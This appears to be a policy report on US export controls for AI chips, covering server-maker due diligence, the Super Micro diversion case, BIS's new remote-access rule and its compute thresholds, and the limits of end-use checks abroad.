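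Hao Global did no business until October 2024, and its office was a vacant suite, but a check for newly formed companies would not have flagged it because Hsu founded it in 2014. The supplier would have learned more from the company's past accounts than from its founding date. In another case, the Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. Smugglers evidently don't need to deal directly with Nvidia or a large server maker.

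Contracts can also require serial-number records. The server maker records the chips in each server and the server's buyer, and each later seller adds the next buyer. If a chip turns up in Shenzhen, investigators can then find the last company that acknowledges having had it. But the records don't reveal a diversion until someone sees the chip, and labels are easy to change. Prosecutors accuse a New York man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A number that software reads from a running chip is harder to fake than one on a label.

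A right to audit lets the server maker visit the site and look at the buyer's records. The contract should let the server maker's compliance staff choose the auditor, because the buyer and the salespeople both want the next shipment to go ahead.

Server makers also receive warranty claims, which can show where machines are and whether anyone is using them. If 5 percent of servers need a new part each year, a buyer with 1,000 servers should make about 50 claims. If it makes none, the servers may still be in boxes, or they may be at a location the buyer doesn't want to disclose. This check costs little because server makers already collect the data. But the warning comes months after delivery, and a smuggler can send broken parts back through the declared address.

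### Lenovo

Lenovo sells servers around the world, so the headquarters test can affect its business even when the final customer has no connection to China. The parent company, Lenovo Group, is incorporated and listed in Hong Kong, and its senior managers work mainly from Beijing and Morrisville, North Carolina. Its largest shareholder, Legend Holdings, is headquartered in Beijing.

Lenovo appears to meet the headquarters test through either its registered seat in Hong Kong or its Beijing offices, since the rules count Hong Kong as part of China. Lenovo could argue that its real head office is in Morrisville, but a supplier would take a large risk by relying on that argument while BIS leaves "headquartered" undefined.

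The table follows covered chips through some possible Lenovo transactions. The factory in Mexico and its German customer are examples.

| Transaction | Does the headquarters test require a license? | What could permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia delivers chips to Lenovo in North Carolina | No, because nothing leaves the United States | No permission needed |
| A supplier in Taiwan ships chips to a Lenovo factory in Mexico | Yes, because of Lenovo's parent company | A license, or possibly a license exception |
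| The factory ships finished servers to a German company for its own use | No, if no other party to the sale meets the test | No permission needed |
| Nvidia ships H200 chips to Lenovo for resale in China | Yes, and the destination also requires one | A license under the January 2026 policy |

The shipment to the factory is the difficult one. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) exception lets sellers supply covered chips to a "private sector end user" for development, production or storage before onward shipment. The recipient must be located outside the restricted countries. The items must also ultimately be for customers outside those countries, according to BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025). BIS created ACM as part of the AI Diffusion Rule and kept it when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026.

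Lenovo's factory in Mexico is in an eligible location and seems to fit that purpose. But § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the regulations restricts the use of license exceptions for covered chips. In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security amended that section to mention companies headquartered in restricted countries, "wherever located." Crowell & Moring advises sellers to apply for a license to supply such companies unless the section leaves an exception available. Whether Lenovo can use ACM therefore depends on that restriction and on the definition of "private sector end user."

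It is unclear whether Lenovo's foreign factories rely on ACM or on individual licenses, or whether Lenovo needs neither because it builds the servers in the United States. A supplier should ask Lenovo which applies before shipping. If Lenovo says it relies on ACM, the supplier should also ask for the legal reasoning, because the supplier is responsible for its own export.

Without an exception, Lenovo's factory in Mexico would face a presumption of denial for H200s and would probably not get them, even though the United States has approved Lenovo to sell the same chip in China.

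That approval became public in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, along with distributors including Lenovo and Taiwan's Foxconn. Lenovo confirmed that it could sell the chips in China under a US export license, according to Thailand Edition, a news aggregator. These sales therefore rely on a license, since ACM couldn't have covered sales to customers in China.

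Each approved customer could reportedly buy up to 75,000 chips, enough for about 9,400 eight-chip servers, either from Nvidia or through intermediaries such as Lenovo, according to Trivium China's *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s* (2026). But the House committee's later figures show 150,000 approved chips for Tencent, twice that limit. BIS may have raised the limit, or it may have approved Tencent's purchases through two sellers. In the second case, adding up the approvals would overstate how many chips Tencent could use.

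### Cutting off Chinese server makers with customers elsewhere

The government could bar Lenovo and other Chinese-owned server makers from handling covered chips, even for customers in Germany or Japan. One argument for a ban is that the server maker is best placed to notice a front company, because it meets the buyer, knows the delivery address and keeps the serial numbers. A server maker run partly from Beijing may be reluctant to report that a large Chinese technology firm is behind a foreign order. The Chinese government can also pressure its managers, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to support state intelligence work.

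Aivres's sales to companies whose data centers serve Alibaba and ByteDance add to this concern. Other server makers could have taken those orders, but their owners would have had no obvious interest in helping Chinese customers.

But if a German company uses its servers itself, Chinese companies gain no computing power from them, whoever built them. A ban would leave that customer with one fewer supplier, and China could retaliate against American computer makers. A large company like Lenovo also has more to lose from a smuggling scandal than a new distributor does. And an American owner doesn't guarantee honest sales, as the charges against people at Super Micro suggest.

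Requiring a license for exports by Chinese-owned server makers seems better than a complete ban. BIS could approve a sale to a German car company quickly and examine a sale to a new cloud company in Malaysia much more closely. It could also require the final customer to confirm delivery directly to BIS, so the check wouldn't depend on the server maker's loyalty.

### The Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people associated with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the allegations against the other two remain unproven.

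According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") to order servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repackage the servers and ship them to China.

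Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of that, about a fifth, allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors don't describe Company-1 as Chinese-owned. If it wasn't, the headquarters test would not have stopped the sales unless someone checking them had learned who was behind the orders.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI effort, and Alibaba as one of the final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company, according to Quartz (2026). Alibaba denies any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Nvidia told Reuters that it expects strict compliance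 from its partners at every level.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Company-1 produced false leases to suggest it had enough data center space, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

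The defendants allegedly displayed non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025, in place of servers that had already gone to China. According to KION, a California television station, Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas while one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for. In December, Sun allegedly helped stage replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection and made false statements to the officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

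The compliance staff could have asked how Company-1 would power the servers. At about $43,000 per chip, the price in the Indonesian deal, an eight-chip server costs about $344,000, so $2.5 billion buys roughly 7,000 of them. Running them all would take about 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling. A forged lease can make a building look big enough, but the local electricity company would know whether the building had that much power connected. If Company-1 said the servers were only in storage, the auditors should have asked why it kept ordering more.

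The company had also missed the alleged scheme in an earlier review. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reported that in 2024, after the company's auditor EY resigned, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion. Dates in the court records indicate that the scheme was already under way. If 5 percent of a company's export transactions are diversions, a random sample of 11 will miss all of them 57 percent of the time. Even if the reviewer had examined a diverted transaction, he or she might have seen only the false documents.

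Prosecutors credited an FBI investigation but did not explain what first exposed the scheme. They released surveillance images of Sun and a broker preparing the replicas, and described encrypted messages about quantities, destinations in China and how to deceive the compliance staff. Super Micro's staff had noticed a problem, but no public evidence shows that their holds or audits led to the case.

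Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has been moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

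Super Micro is not a defendant and has called itself a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company had dismissed some employees and disciplined others in sales, technical support and business development. The investigation also found no evidence that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. That finding does not rule out indirect sales, because a banned buyer can use a front company that is not on a banned list.

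Other inquiries into Super Micro continue. A federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission have demanded documents from the company, and authorities in Taiwan detained four of its employees for questioning in July. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that the company had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro says it has been responsive.

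### What Chinese procurement records show

Investigators can also look for restricted chips in Chinese buyers' public tenders. In April 2024, Reuters reported, based on a review of hundreds of tender documents, that ten Chinese organizations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips after the November 2023 controls took effect, in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Taiwan's Gigabyte. The sellers were little-known Chinese retailers, and Reuters could not tell whether they had bought the chips before the rules changed. The tenders are therefore weak evidence of new smuggling, though they are good evidence that the chips were available in China.

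In July 2026, The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners with a database of government procurement records. It found that at least 23 of the partners, about a fifth, had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations with military ties. The organizations included five of the seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense," subsidiaries of three large defense contractors, and a unit of the People's Liberation Army.

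Winning a bid doesn't prove that the supplier delivered anything, and the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products. Some buyers requested Nvidia chips or matching specifications in their tenders, but Nvidia's less powerful products have never needed a license. The average contract was worth about $250,000, less than the price of one eight-chip server in the Indonesian deal. The study also counted buyers whose names the Chinese government had concealed. A concealed name usually indicates a sensitive state organization, but not necessarily a military one.

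The count could also be too low. It left out partners with no records in the database and universities that do defense work but are not on the Entity List. Private sales don't appear in government tenders, and a buyer of smuggled chips has good reason to avoid a public tender.

The Wire China's findings on ownership are more useful to a seller. One Nvidia partner, Changkuai, says on its website that it was founded in 2023. The site is registered to Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List. The three inventors named on Changkuai's patent applications share names with inventors at Sugon and Nettrix, which are also on the list. Different people can have the same name, and none of this proves that a listed company controls Changkuai. But Nvidia could have found these links in public records before accepting Changkuai as a partner.

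Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network, and that joining doesn't mean the company receives Nvidia's products. If so, a seller should not treat a company's listing as a "partner" on Nvidia's website as a sign that Nvidia has checked it.

### Tracing servers after the first sale

The first sale, from Nvidia to a large server maker, loses relatively little information because both companies are easy to find and can match serial numbers. A sale straight to a data center operator is also fairly easy to follow. Most of the information is lost when a server maker or supplier sells to a company that passes the servers on, as Company-1 allegedly did and Hao Global admitted doing. The seller's records can then look complete but name the wrong user.

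The most useful new duty would be for the operator of the final data center to account for one batch of servers before receiving the next. The operator would confirm, by serial number, that the servers were installed and running at a named site. It would send this confirmation to the server maker's compliance staff and to BIS, without going through the distributor or the sales team. The server maker would also have to tell BIS before an executive could override a compliance hold.

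If servers were shipped in batches of 500, a front company could divert about $172 million worth at the Indonesian price before it had to show that any were running. That is still a lot of computing power, but a small part of $2.5 billion. Honest buyers would sometimes have to wait because a building was late, and BIS would need a way to approve longer storage. A dishonest operator could connect the servers, send the confirmation and then move them, so someone would still have to check the site later.

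## Finding out who uses a data center's chips

A data center operator can account for every server by serial number and still have rented all of them to a company in Shanghai. Using chips in someone else's data center over a network, usually by renting them, is called remote access. Some military systems, such as autonomous weapons, need chips to be physically present. But *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that rented chips are more than enough to train a leading AI model or analyze intelligence.

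### How INF Tech got its computing power

In the Indonesian deal, the Shanghai startup INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips, apparently without anyone having to lie. Nvidia's sale to Aivres in California was not an export. Aivres could then ship the 32 racks to the telecoms company Indosat without a license, because Indonesia was not yet a destination that required one and sellers understood the headquarters test to apply only to Indosat and the other parties to the sale. INF Tech signed a contract to use the servers rather than buying any hardware, and BIS's older advice did not treat such use as an export.

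Qi Yuan, who founded INF Tech and heads the AI institute at Fudan University, had representatives in the negotiations, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. So the sale could have gone ahead even after an accurate and complete customer check on Indosat. A former Commerce Department official told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customers in such a deal.

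Tan, citing the same investigation, says the servers are in an Indonesian data center that INF Tech uses remotely, so PC Gamer's report that they went to China is probably wrong.

Tan thinks 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models today, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training V3, one of the best open models of 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which are weaker than Blackwell chips. Other Chinese companies have rented far more chips than INF Tech. Tencent, for example, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s.

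### Earlier proposals

In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for companies that rent out computing power. The companies would keep records, identify customers who rent very large amounts, and report high-risk customers to the US government. Egan and Heim argued that renting is easier to control than selling, because an operator can limit a customer's use or suspend access at any time, while a seller can't do either once a chip has shipped. Congress never enacted the scheme.

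The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. Its rule would have required American providers of "infrastructure as a service," which rent out raw computing power, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The i2Coalition, a trade group for cloud providers and web hosts, told the department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses. The checks would presumably cost these businesses more per customer than they would cost Amazon or Google. The Biden administration left office a year later without finishing the rule, and in May 2026 Tan still described the cloud as largely unregulated.

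The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

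The Senate version is narrower than the House bill and covers only infrastructure as a service. A Chinese company could avoid it by training on a managed platform, where the provider runs the chips and the customer works through software tools. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends adding such platforms. The House bill seems to go further and include ordinary software services, which could give BIS control over foreigners' access to American AI models.

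### The elements of § 744.24

With *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added § 744.24 to the export regulations on November 19, 2026, without waiting for the bill. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

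A seller now needs a license if it knows that covered chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies that meet the headquarters test. The control applies to both the more powerful and less powerful groups of chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It covers data centers in any foreign country, including those run by American companies.

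Sellers can't use license exceptions, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Most sales of the same chips to a Chinese company face a presumption of denial, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get permission to rent chips than to buy them. This makes some sense, since an operator can cut off a customer who breaks the conditions.

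The 12 million can be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers," whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole." A digital link is enough, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing one pool of chips between two buildings.

BIS reads the word "for" broadly. Suppose a data center rents chips to a Singapore company that trains models for a company in Shanghai. According to Holland & Knight, this counts as providing computing power for the Shanghai company. It also counts if the Singapore company only takes part in the training, or if it supplies the Shanghai company with models. Supplying models could cover a lot of ordinary business, such as a French software company that rents 1,000 H100s, builds a translation model and sells it in 30 countries, including to one bank in Shanghai. BIS probably wasn't thinking of that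 company, but the wording seems to include it.

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain the data center's checks on its own customers and be able to give them to BIS. If the operator will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This stops sellers from accepting "our customers are confidential" as an answer. It is less effective against an operator that gives a convincing false answer, because the seller then has records showing that it asked.

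Chips can also come under the rule after delivery. A Malaysian operator might buy 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, then rent 900 of them to a company from Chengdu two years later. The servers haven't moved, but BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license. This applies even if the operator bought the servers secondhand and wasn't involved in the original export. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that sellers who ship without a license must therefore warn the recipient about the requirement. A foreign operator may first learn of the rule from this warning.

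Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions." WilmerHale points out that BIS didn't identify which prohibition this license would lift. In practice, an operator without a license risks being unable to buy more American chips, which matters less if it already has all it needs.

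The control doesn't apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system," which ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as videos on a social media app. A system that generates new text, images or other content doesn't qualify. The seller must report to BIS the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the seller made. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exception, because it says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license. A seller should ask BIS which version applies.

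The exception is also hard to check. A company like ByteDance needs chips for both recommendations and language models, and the same chips can run either. The operator would have to know at all times what the customer is running to confirm that the customer uses the chips "exclusively" for recommendations.

### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

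A data center crosses the threshold when it provides 758 H100s. With newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review. Each of the 32 racks that Indosat bought has a TPP of about 2.6 million, so five are enough to cross the threshold. All 32 have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. But the new threshold applies to access, which is harder to measure than purchases.

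TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 758 H100s for an afternoon exceeds it, while one who rents 757 all year does not. It is also unclear how to count a customer who has access to a shared pool of 5,000 chips but never uses more than 200 at once. The word "access" suggests that all 5,000 count, so a careful operator would limit how many chips the customer's account can use.

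Law firms also describe the total differently. WilmerHale adds up the access of all companies within the rule's scope, while Katten describes computing power supplied to "a" company and advises operators to track it for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s at the same site, their combined total is about 15.8 million, and the operator needs a license under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's. The quoted text refers to "companies," which favors WilmerHale's reading. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and it would be worth asking it to clarify this.

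### The 50 percent reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also announced in November that the older headquarters test, in § 744.23, already covers some renting. That section requires a license to ship covered chips "for an entity" that meets the test. According to BIS, this includes shipments to someone else's data center if a Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser. It also includes shipments to a data center where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, which BIS defines as using more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

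The 50 percent test can apply to a small data center with one large Chinese customer, while the threshold in § 744.24 can apply to a huge one where Chinese customers are a minority. The table applies both controls to an invented Shanghai company that rents H100s. "Total" is the TPP of all the chips the company rents.

| What the company rents | Total TPP | License under § 744.24? | License under the 50 percent reading? |
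|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of the 2,000 chips at one foreign site | 11.1 million | No | No (35 percent) |
| 700 of the 1,000 chips at one foreign site | 11.1 million | No | Yes (70 percent) |
| 4,900 of the 10,000 chips at one foreign site | 77.6 million | Yes | No (49 percent) |
| 700 of the 2,000 chips at each of five unlinked foreign sites | 55.4 million | No | No |
| The same five sites, linked | 55.4 million | Yes | No |
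| 3,500 chips in Virginia | 55.4 million | No | No |

By renting at five unlinked sites, the company gets more than four times the threshold without anyone needing a license. Training one large model across the sites would be slow, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. But the company can still use each site for a separate job, such as adapting a smaller model or answering users' questions.

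If the company connects the five sites to train one model, the sites may become "linked." An operator that owns all five would probably notice. If five different operators own them, each sees only its own 700 chips, and none can work out the total without the customer's help. Tan warns that companies can spread training across several clusters to hide how much computing power they use. They can also rent through a different shell company at each site.

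Splitting is practical for a company the size of INF Tech, which could get its 2,304 chips from seven sites without using more than 333 at any of them. It would be much harder for the whole Chinese industry. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad. Dividing that many into lots of 757 would take nearly 900 unlinked sites.

BIS could make splitting harder by requiring operators to report every customer that meets the headquarters test and rents more than, say, 1 million TPP, or about 64 H100s. It could then add up each customer's rentals across operators. Small operators would have more paperwork, and the reports would still miss a customer behind a good front company. But a Chinese company renting under its own name could no longer stay under the threshold just by splitting its rentals among five suppliers.

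### Renting inside the United States

The chips in Virginia, like RiCloud's servers in San Jose, need no license because nobody exports them. A Shanghai company that loses its servers in Johor can therefore try to rent the same number from an American provider.

Tan argues that Chinese companies have probably preferred Southeast Asia so far because the US government can more easily collect intelligence in the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government obtain information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to.

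This is an argument for leaving the American route open, since US agencies might learn how good Chinese models are becoming. But the government would be giving Chinese developers computing power in exchange for that information. It also might not learn much, because a company with something to hide could use American servers only for its least sensitive work. Tan thinks closing the foreign and domestic routes together makes sense. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close both, because it covers foreigners' remote access to American chips inside the United States as well as abroad.

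Tan also reports a broader argument against restricting cloud access. Threatening to cut off Chinese customers may be more useful in negotiations than doing so, and the United States can carry out the threat only once. This argument is less convincing now that BIS has chosen case-by-case licensing, because BIS can approve more or fewer licenses as relations change.

### Whether BIS can apply the rule to past deals

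BIS interprets its rules as having required a license to ship servers in 2024 to a Malaysian data center used mainly by a Beijing company. BIS says companies that violated the rules should voluntarily disclose the violation. The law firm Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

BIS has a reasonable argument from the text, since a seller can ship servers to Malaysia "for" a company in Beijing. This reading also doesn't directly contradict the agency's older advice. Latham & Watkins explain that BIS concluded in 2009 that a company providing computing power was not the exporter of what its users produced, whereas the 50 percent test applies to the company that ships the hardware.

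But very few people seem to have understood the 2023 rule this way. The wording Holland & Knight quotes from § 744.23 contains no 50 percent figure. The older opinions had led lawyers to conclude that US controls did not bar data centers from renting to Chinese customers, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, and Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable," and National Law Review mocks them.

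BIS would probably struggle to penalize a seller who followed the common reading before November 2026. Its best cases would be those where a Chinese company effectively ordered the hardware. The Indosat deal is closer to that than most, since INF Tech was already the client when Indosat bought the racks. Public accounts don't give the share of the data center's total computing power that INF Tech uses, so it is unclear whether that share would meet the 50 percent test.

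### Whether BIS has the authority at all

BIS has clearer authority over new sales than over chips that are already installed. A seller who ships 1,000 H100s to a data center abroad is exporting them, no matter who rents them later. BIS has long controlled exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods, and Tan writes that it could always have attached conditions on renting to its chip export licenses.

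Nothing is shipped when an operator changes customers, so BIS relies on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. That gives it some basis in its own regulations, but the underlying law doesn't mention remote access, which is why Congress has been considering a bill. A court could uphold the requirement for new shipments and strike down the one for existing customers.

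Many operators may comply even if a requirement is legally doubtful. A data center in Johor that challenges BIS in court, for example, may soon need the agency's permission to buy its next generation of chips.

### What an operator can find out

Besides payments and the number of chips in use, an operator can see the network addresses from which users connect. Latham & Watkins suggests screening those addresses and keeping logs of who uses the system. A customer can hide its location with a virtual private network, so an address in Singapore is weak evidence that the user is there. Regular logins from Hangzhou would still be a good reason to ask more questions.

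The contract should require the customer to name its ultimate parent and say whether it trains or supplies models for anyone else. Katten also advises operators to forbid resale and use by restricted companies, and to reserve the rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Suspension is the most useful of these because it takes effect immediately and doesn't require moving any hardware.

The operator should then compare the rental with the customer's business. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 700 H100s cost about $12 million a year. If a Singapore startup with 12 employees and no revenue rents that many, the operator should ask who is paying and who will get the finished model.

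A customer can be sold or start working for someone else after the initial checks. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. An operator should therefore repeat the ownership check at least once a year, and also when a customer asks for many more chips or a new company starts paying its bills. Each time, it should add up the computing power across linked sites, because two modest contracts can together exceed the threshold.

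These checks take staff time, and Tan warns that they may also lead some foreign operators to prefer Chinese chips if American ones come with more questions about customers. But Chinese suppliers don't currently have many AI chips to export, so few operators can make that choice yet.

### Early effects

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and the deadline for existing data centers was more than two months away. Some evidence shows how companies are preparing, but almost none shows how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

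The most concrete change is Nvidia's reported demand that foreign cloud companies earn most of their revenue outside China. It roughly matches BIS's 50 percent reading, although it is based on revenue instead of computing power. The demand is not evidence that any operator has dropped a Chinese customer.

Lenders may become more cautious. The law firm Katten advises them to check export compliance before financing a data center and to treat violations as a possible loan default. A bank that follows this advice could delay a project whose main customer is Chinese, but the advice isn't evidence that any financing has stalled.

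The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November 2026. Moonshot could avoid this worst case if its suppliers get licenses, if it splits its rentals between sites or if it rents in the United States. It may also have reasons to exaggerate the damage, or to play it down for investors.

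BIS could have better evidence after February 17, when it will know how many data centers applied for licenses and how many it approved. If few apply, Chinese customers may have left, or operators may have moved them to smaller, unlinked sites or ignored the deadline. To tell which of these happened, BIS would need to compare the operators' customer records from before and after the deadline, and find out how much Chinese companies had begun renting from American providers.

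## Checking where the chips are after delivery

Contracts, customer checks and serial-number records describe where chips should be. To find out where they are, BIS can send an officer to look, and it has done these "end-use checks" for decades. A newer method, location verification, uses software to estimate a chip's location from how quickly the chip responds to a message. No US law requires location verification yet.

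### How an end-use check works

Before shipment, a pre-license check tests whether the buyer is genuine, and after delivery, a post-shipment verification tests whether the goods are where they should be.

Specialists in the United States choose what to check, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). They search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations, and submit their choices for approval. They also try to get the license, the invoice and pictures of the goods from the exporter.

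BIS officers cannot force their way into a building abroad, so they need the cooperation of the foreign government and the company. BIS notifies one or both in advance and arranges the visit with the US embassy. The notice gives a dishonest company time to prepare, as allegedly happened with the replica servers in the Super Micro case.

At the site, the officer confirms that the goods are there and that the company is using them as declared. For AI servers, the officer should do more than count machines and read labels. The officer could pick 20 servers at random from the invoice, ask the operator to start them, and use software to read the chips' serial numbers. The officer could also check the electricity meter, because a hall full of replicas uses almost no power. To learn who uses the chips, the officer would need to see rental contracts and access logs, which the operator may not want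 to show.

The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. "Favorable" means everything was in order. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as missing goods. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or nobody could find it.

After an unfavorable check, BIS is supposed to open a preliminary investigation and put the company on an internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of later license applications. After an unverified check, BIS also puts the company on the watch list and can add it to the public Unverified List.

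Sellers can't use license exceptions to ship to a company on the Unverified List. If the goods need no license, the seller must first get a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks. These restrictions are much milder than those of the Entity List, and a company can get off the Unverified List by letting BIS complete the check.

### Checks, officers and results

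The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, but a pre-license check is of little use against a buyer that hides its Chinese parent, because the seller may then never apply for a license.

BIS did not publish how many of the 1,840 checks had unfavorable results or how many involved AI chips. A law from August 2025 requires BIS to report to congressional committees each year on end-use checks and on license applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

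The most recent breakdown of results covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which BIS rated 6 percent unfavorable and 14 percent unverified. The State Department runs a separate program for weapons exports, and just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These rates don't measure how often buyers divert goods in general, because officials choose to check shipments that look suspicious.

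BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to a House bill published on Congress.wiki. It has had officers in cities such as Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt and New Delhi. Many officers cover several countries, and dozens of countries have no officer. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that one officer was responsible for both Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer's territory included Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, where much of the suspected AI chip diversion has taken place.

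The 11 export control officers did about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. That is about 147 each, or three a week, with travel and paperwork to fit in as well. An officer on that schedule could hardly spend several days in a data center with thousands of servers. BIS says it is greatly increasing its enforcement staff in 2026, and Congress has provided money specifically for more export control officers.

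### What auditors found

The Commerce Department's inspector general published two audits of end-use checks in 2026. The first, in May, examined how BIS handled exports that might reach Russia, but the same system covers AI chips.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who chose the checks and found that each worked differently. One looked for shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. The specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack." Most did not know about or use BIS's guide to choosing targets.

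The follow-up was also poor. Of the 94 companies or other parties with unverified checks, BIS had left 15 off the watch list and added 19 more only after the auditors asked about them. In one case, adding the party took 706 days. BIS added 8 of the 94 to the public Unverified List. It did not add one company that had ignored its request for a visit and had no office at its Hong Kong location, although the officer had recommended listing it.

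The inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many risky shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush their visits. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. BIS is right that a quota can lead to worse inspections, but without an estimate of how many checks are enough, it is hard to say how many officers Congress should fund.

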